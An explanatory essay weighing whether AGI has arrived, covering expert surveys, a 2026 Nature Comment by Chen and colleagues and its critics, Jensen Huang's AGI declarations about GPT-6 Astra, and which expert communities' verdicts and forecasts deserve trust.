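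Seventy-six percent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models mentioned in The Decoder's headline. Because it was about method, the answers are little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within three years could have answered "very unlikely".

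The answer is also hard to apply to systems from 2026, because people took the survey before those systems existed. Some respondents might say that the newer models succeeded through scaling, while others might credit new training methods.

When asked to choose a goal, 77% preferred to prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. This gives some support to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want the field to give up AGI as its overall goal. But respondents had to choose between options that don't exclude each other, so a researcher who wants to build AGI safely may have chosen the first because it sounds safer.

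### The claim in Nature

In an invited Comment in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics argued that current large language models already meet a reasonable criterion for general intelligence. They were Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist; and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth (abilities in many areas) and depth (strong performance in each). In their view, a system doesn't need to know everything, work like a human brain, exceed human ability or be perfect, since nobody demands perfection of people either.

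Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes the Comment's three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two levels and that requiring the third would be unfair.

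Much of their case is that we should judge machines as we judge other people, from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their answers to several objections. They argue that models that invent facts can still be intelligent, since people have false memories. They also say a system doesn't need its own goals, because an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent. And they note that a slow learner can end up as good as a fast one, like a chess master who took ten years to reach the level someone else reached in one.

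That last answer conflicts with Chollet's definition, under which the fast learner is more intelligent. No measurement could show which definition is right, because both sides already agree that language models need far more data than children do.

### What the critics dispute

Some replies challenge the evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their response in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that developers increasingly train models for benchmarks, and that models often do worse in real settings that differ only slightly from the tests. They also say that models struggle with long projects and need people to set up and correct their work. Researchers can test these claims, and should repeat the tests with newer models because several of the cited studies date from 2025 or earlier.

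They also cite an economic estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence here because the estimate depends on how companies use AI, and Chen and colleagues explicitly deny that profitability is part of intelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments, and that definitions based on benchmarks or paid work came later. Robustness was indeed central to some early definitions. But Nilsson proposed defining human-level AI by paid work in 2005, with his employment test, two years before the formal definition of intelligence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite.

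**Does it matter how a system produces its answers?** In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough table of stored replies could handle any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be bigger than the visible universe, but Maudlin is only arguing that the right outputs don't logically guarantee intelligence, which seems correct. His argument doesn't show that language models are like the table, and when he calls them unintelligent systems with generally good outputs, he assumes what Chen and colleagues deny.

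Quattrociocchi and colleagues support a similar view with an experiment on news sources. Language models often gave the same reliability ratings as people but relied on different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Because this overconfidence is visible in the models' behaviour, it is better evidence that the models lack an ability than that testers need to look beyond behaviour.

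In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. He says engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain its behaviour without assuming intelligence. He would accept that a system is AGI only with evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

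It's hard to see how any machine could pass that test, because a program's code, data and inputs always account for its output in some sense. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular equation, just as knowing that neurons send electrical signals doesn't explain how a mathematician solves it. Bergen himself says that researchers don't understand why language models turned out so capable.

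**Are the criteria consistent?** Another Daily Nous commenter, Daniel Story, noticed a tension in the Comment. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics point to tasks that involve a body, they reply that requiring a body is anthropocentric. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Story's objection is good if controlling a body is a cognitive task. Chen and colleagues could avoid it by limiting their definition to tasks that don't require movement, as FRI does.

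*Turing cycles* (2026) finds a larger problem in the question itself, saying the Comment slips from general intelligence to AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, a philosophical theory that identifies mental states by what they do. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every test result in the Comment and still reject its conclusion. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, calls the piece excellent but qualifies its claim by adding the words "jagged" and "operational" to AGI.

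| Point in dispute | Type of disagreement | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models fail on problems unlike their training data? | Evidence | Results on new problems that developers haven't seen |
| Do models notice when they lack information? | Evidence | Questions with missing or conflicting facts |
| Did AGI originally mean robust competence? | Evidence about history | Early papers on AGI |
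| Does general intelligence require goals of one's own? | Criteria | Arguments about what the term is for |
| Does it require a body? | Criteria | A clear limit on which tasks count |
| Does it matter how a system reaches its answers? | Criteria | Agreement on whether AGI refers to an ability or a type of mind |

Better test results would help answer the questions about evidence, but Vannacci and Maudlin would have no reason to change their minds even if every model became reliable.

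### "AGI has arrived"

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Jacobs (2026), in *“We've achieved AGI,” says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports that Huang said an AI could already do this, and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. Huang thought an AI agent might create an app that succeeded instantly and then faded. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

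The claim in March had a criterion, and most of the dispute was about how low it was. An AI could meet it by making a game that goes viral for two months, even if that AI couldn't manage a single employee.

Huang gave no criterion for his second claim, on 6 September. He wrote on X that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on Nvidia's chips. One supporter called him the "most credible referee", while Marcus asked whether he had a financial reason for the claim, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Huang promised another 400,000 chips in the same post.

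OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was vaguer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he said at the launch that people might look back and decide AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He later wrote that the "AGI era" was beginning whether one chose this model, the last one or the next one, which makes his claim very hard to refute.

Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also said that Astra met only one or two of ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus accepted Astra as a major advance in areas such as programming but saw no evidence that its abilities were general.

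Marcus was right that a claim without a definition can't be tested. His ten criteria are a less convincing way to judge Astra, because they are the tasks from his bet with Brundage and several are too hard for almost any human.

The consultancy Forrester made this criticism in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accusing Marcus of helping to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifting to the ten tasks in the bet. But Marcus and Brundage published the bet in December 2024, before the definition appeared in October 2025, so Marcus didn't make up harder criteria in response to Astra.

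Forrester says that Astra meets the criteria for learning, collaboration and building tools that the firm published in August 2025. Forrester deserves credit for writing the criteria down first. But its lowest stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision, which doesn't fit the word "general" well. Forrester also writes that Astra barely meets two of the three criteria and that it loses what it has learned when a session ends. A system like that wouldn't qualify as AGI under Chollet's definition or FRI's.

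### Whose verdict deserves weight

Access and independence matter most when an expert community decides whether a system met a criterion. A range of disciplines matters more when it decides whether the criterion was good, since an economist may notice a problem that a programmer misses. The best evidence of how far to trust a community's prediction is its record of earlier predictions.

| Who judges | Range | Independence from developers | Stated reasons | Track record |
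|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | Many AI researchers, but few people from other fields | Mixed | Mostly numbers | Some dated predictions |
| FRI's expert panel | AI, policy, economics and industry | Mixed, since it includes industry leaders | 1.7 million words of explanations | Frequent forecasts, at least one of them probably too low |
| AAAI's respondents | Mostly academics, with some from companies | Fairly high | A report by 24 researchers | Hard to check, since the answers have no dates |
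| Chen and colleagues | Philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science | University academics | A detailed public argument | None for claims like this |
| Jensen Huang | One executive | Low, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies | None in September | Two declarations within six months |

A large number of survey respondents can make it easy to overlook who they are. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which 170 people answered. Only 29 came from a group of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably think it more achievable than other researchers do. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people at a conference on human-level AI did expect it sooner than those at two broader conferences, and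 were more certain. The experts in Knoxville, who couldn't agree on one path to AGI, also all came from the specialized AGI community.

Specialists may still be right. They may have thought about the question more carefully, and people who work at AI companies can see models that the public can't. But if their forecasts differ from everyone else's, readers need to know whether the reason is better information, a selection effect or a financial interest. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence, and any of the three could explain the difference.

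Forecasts are more valuable when they come with reasons. If a company's chief scientist predicts AGI in 2028 because of an unreleased model, an outside evaluator could ask to test that model. If he gives only the date, outsiders can only compare his forecast with other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's written explanations let readers see which assumptions lead to forecasts of fast or slow progress, even when those forecasts turn out to be wrong.

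80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, concludes that none of the groups is especially reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on events a few months or years away. Nobody has a long record of predicting AGI, so a good record on benchmarks or elections is only indirect evidence. The review notes that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. They may all have learned from the same surprising progress, or they may have influenced each other.

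### What open forums add

Philosophers and other interested readers commenting on Daily Nous found several weaknesses in the Nature Comment soon after it was published, including the one Story raised about the body. Story wrote that he had read the piece quickly, and another critic repeatedly said that he wasn't an expert, but readers can still check their objections against the text.

Forum users also found an error in FRI's reports. FRI had described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each one as the best match. It then presented the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities, but the two can differ greatly. If everyone were certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, they would all answer 30% for "rapid" despite thinking it had no chance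 of happening. In the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, a user thanks FRI for revising the report and the post, and credits another user, titotal, with a full explanation of the mistake.

Forums are worse at reaching a verdict. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, one person argues that the term "AGI" only makes sense in contrast to narrow AI, so a true AGI can't have exceptions. Another compares AGI to a house. From across the city, it's useful to treat the house as a single point and ask which way it is, but this stops working as you get close. Both remarks about criteria are sensible, and neither depends on what any particular system can do, but the discussion has no procedure for choosing between them.

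A forum's membership is also unknown. Anyone can check titotal's explanation without knowing who titotal is, but if 60% of commenters said that AGI had arrived, the result would be hard to interpret. They might be researchers who use the latest models every day, or people who clicked on the thread because they already agreed with its title.
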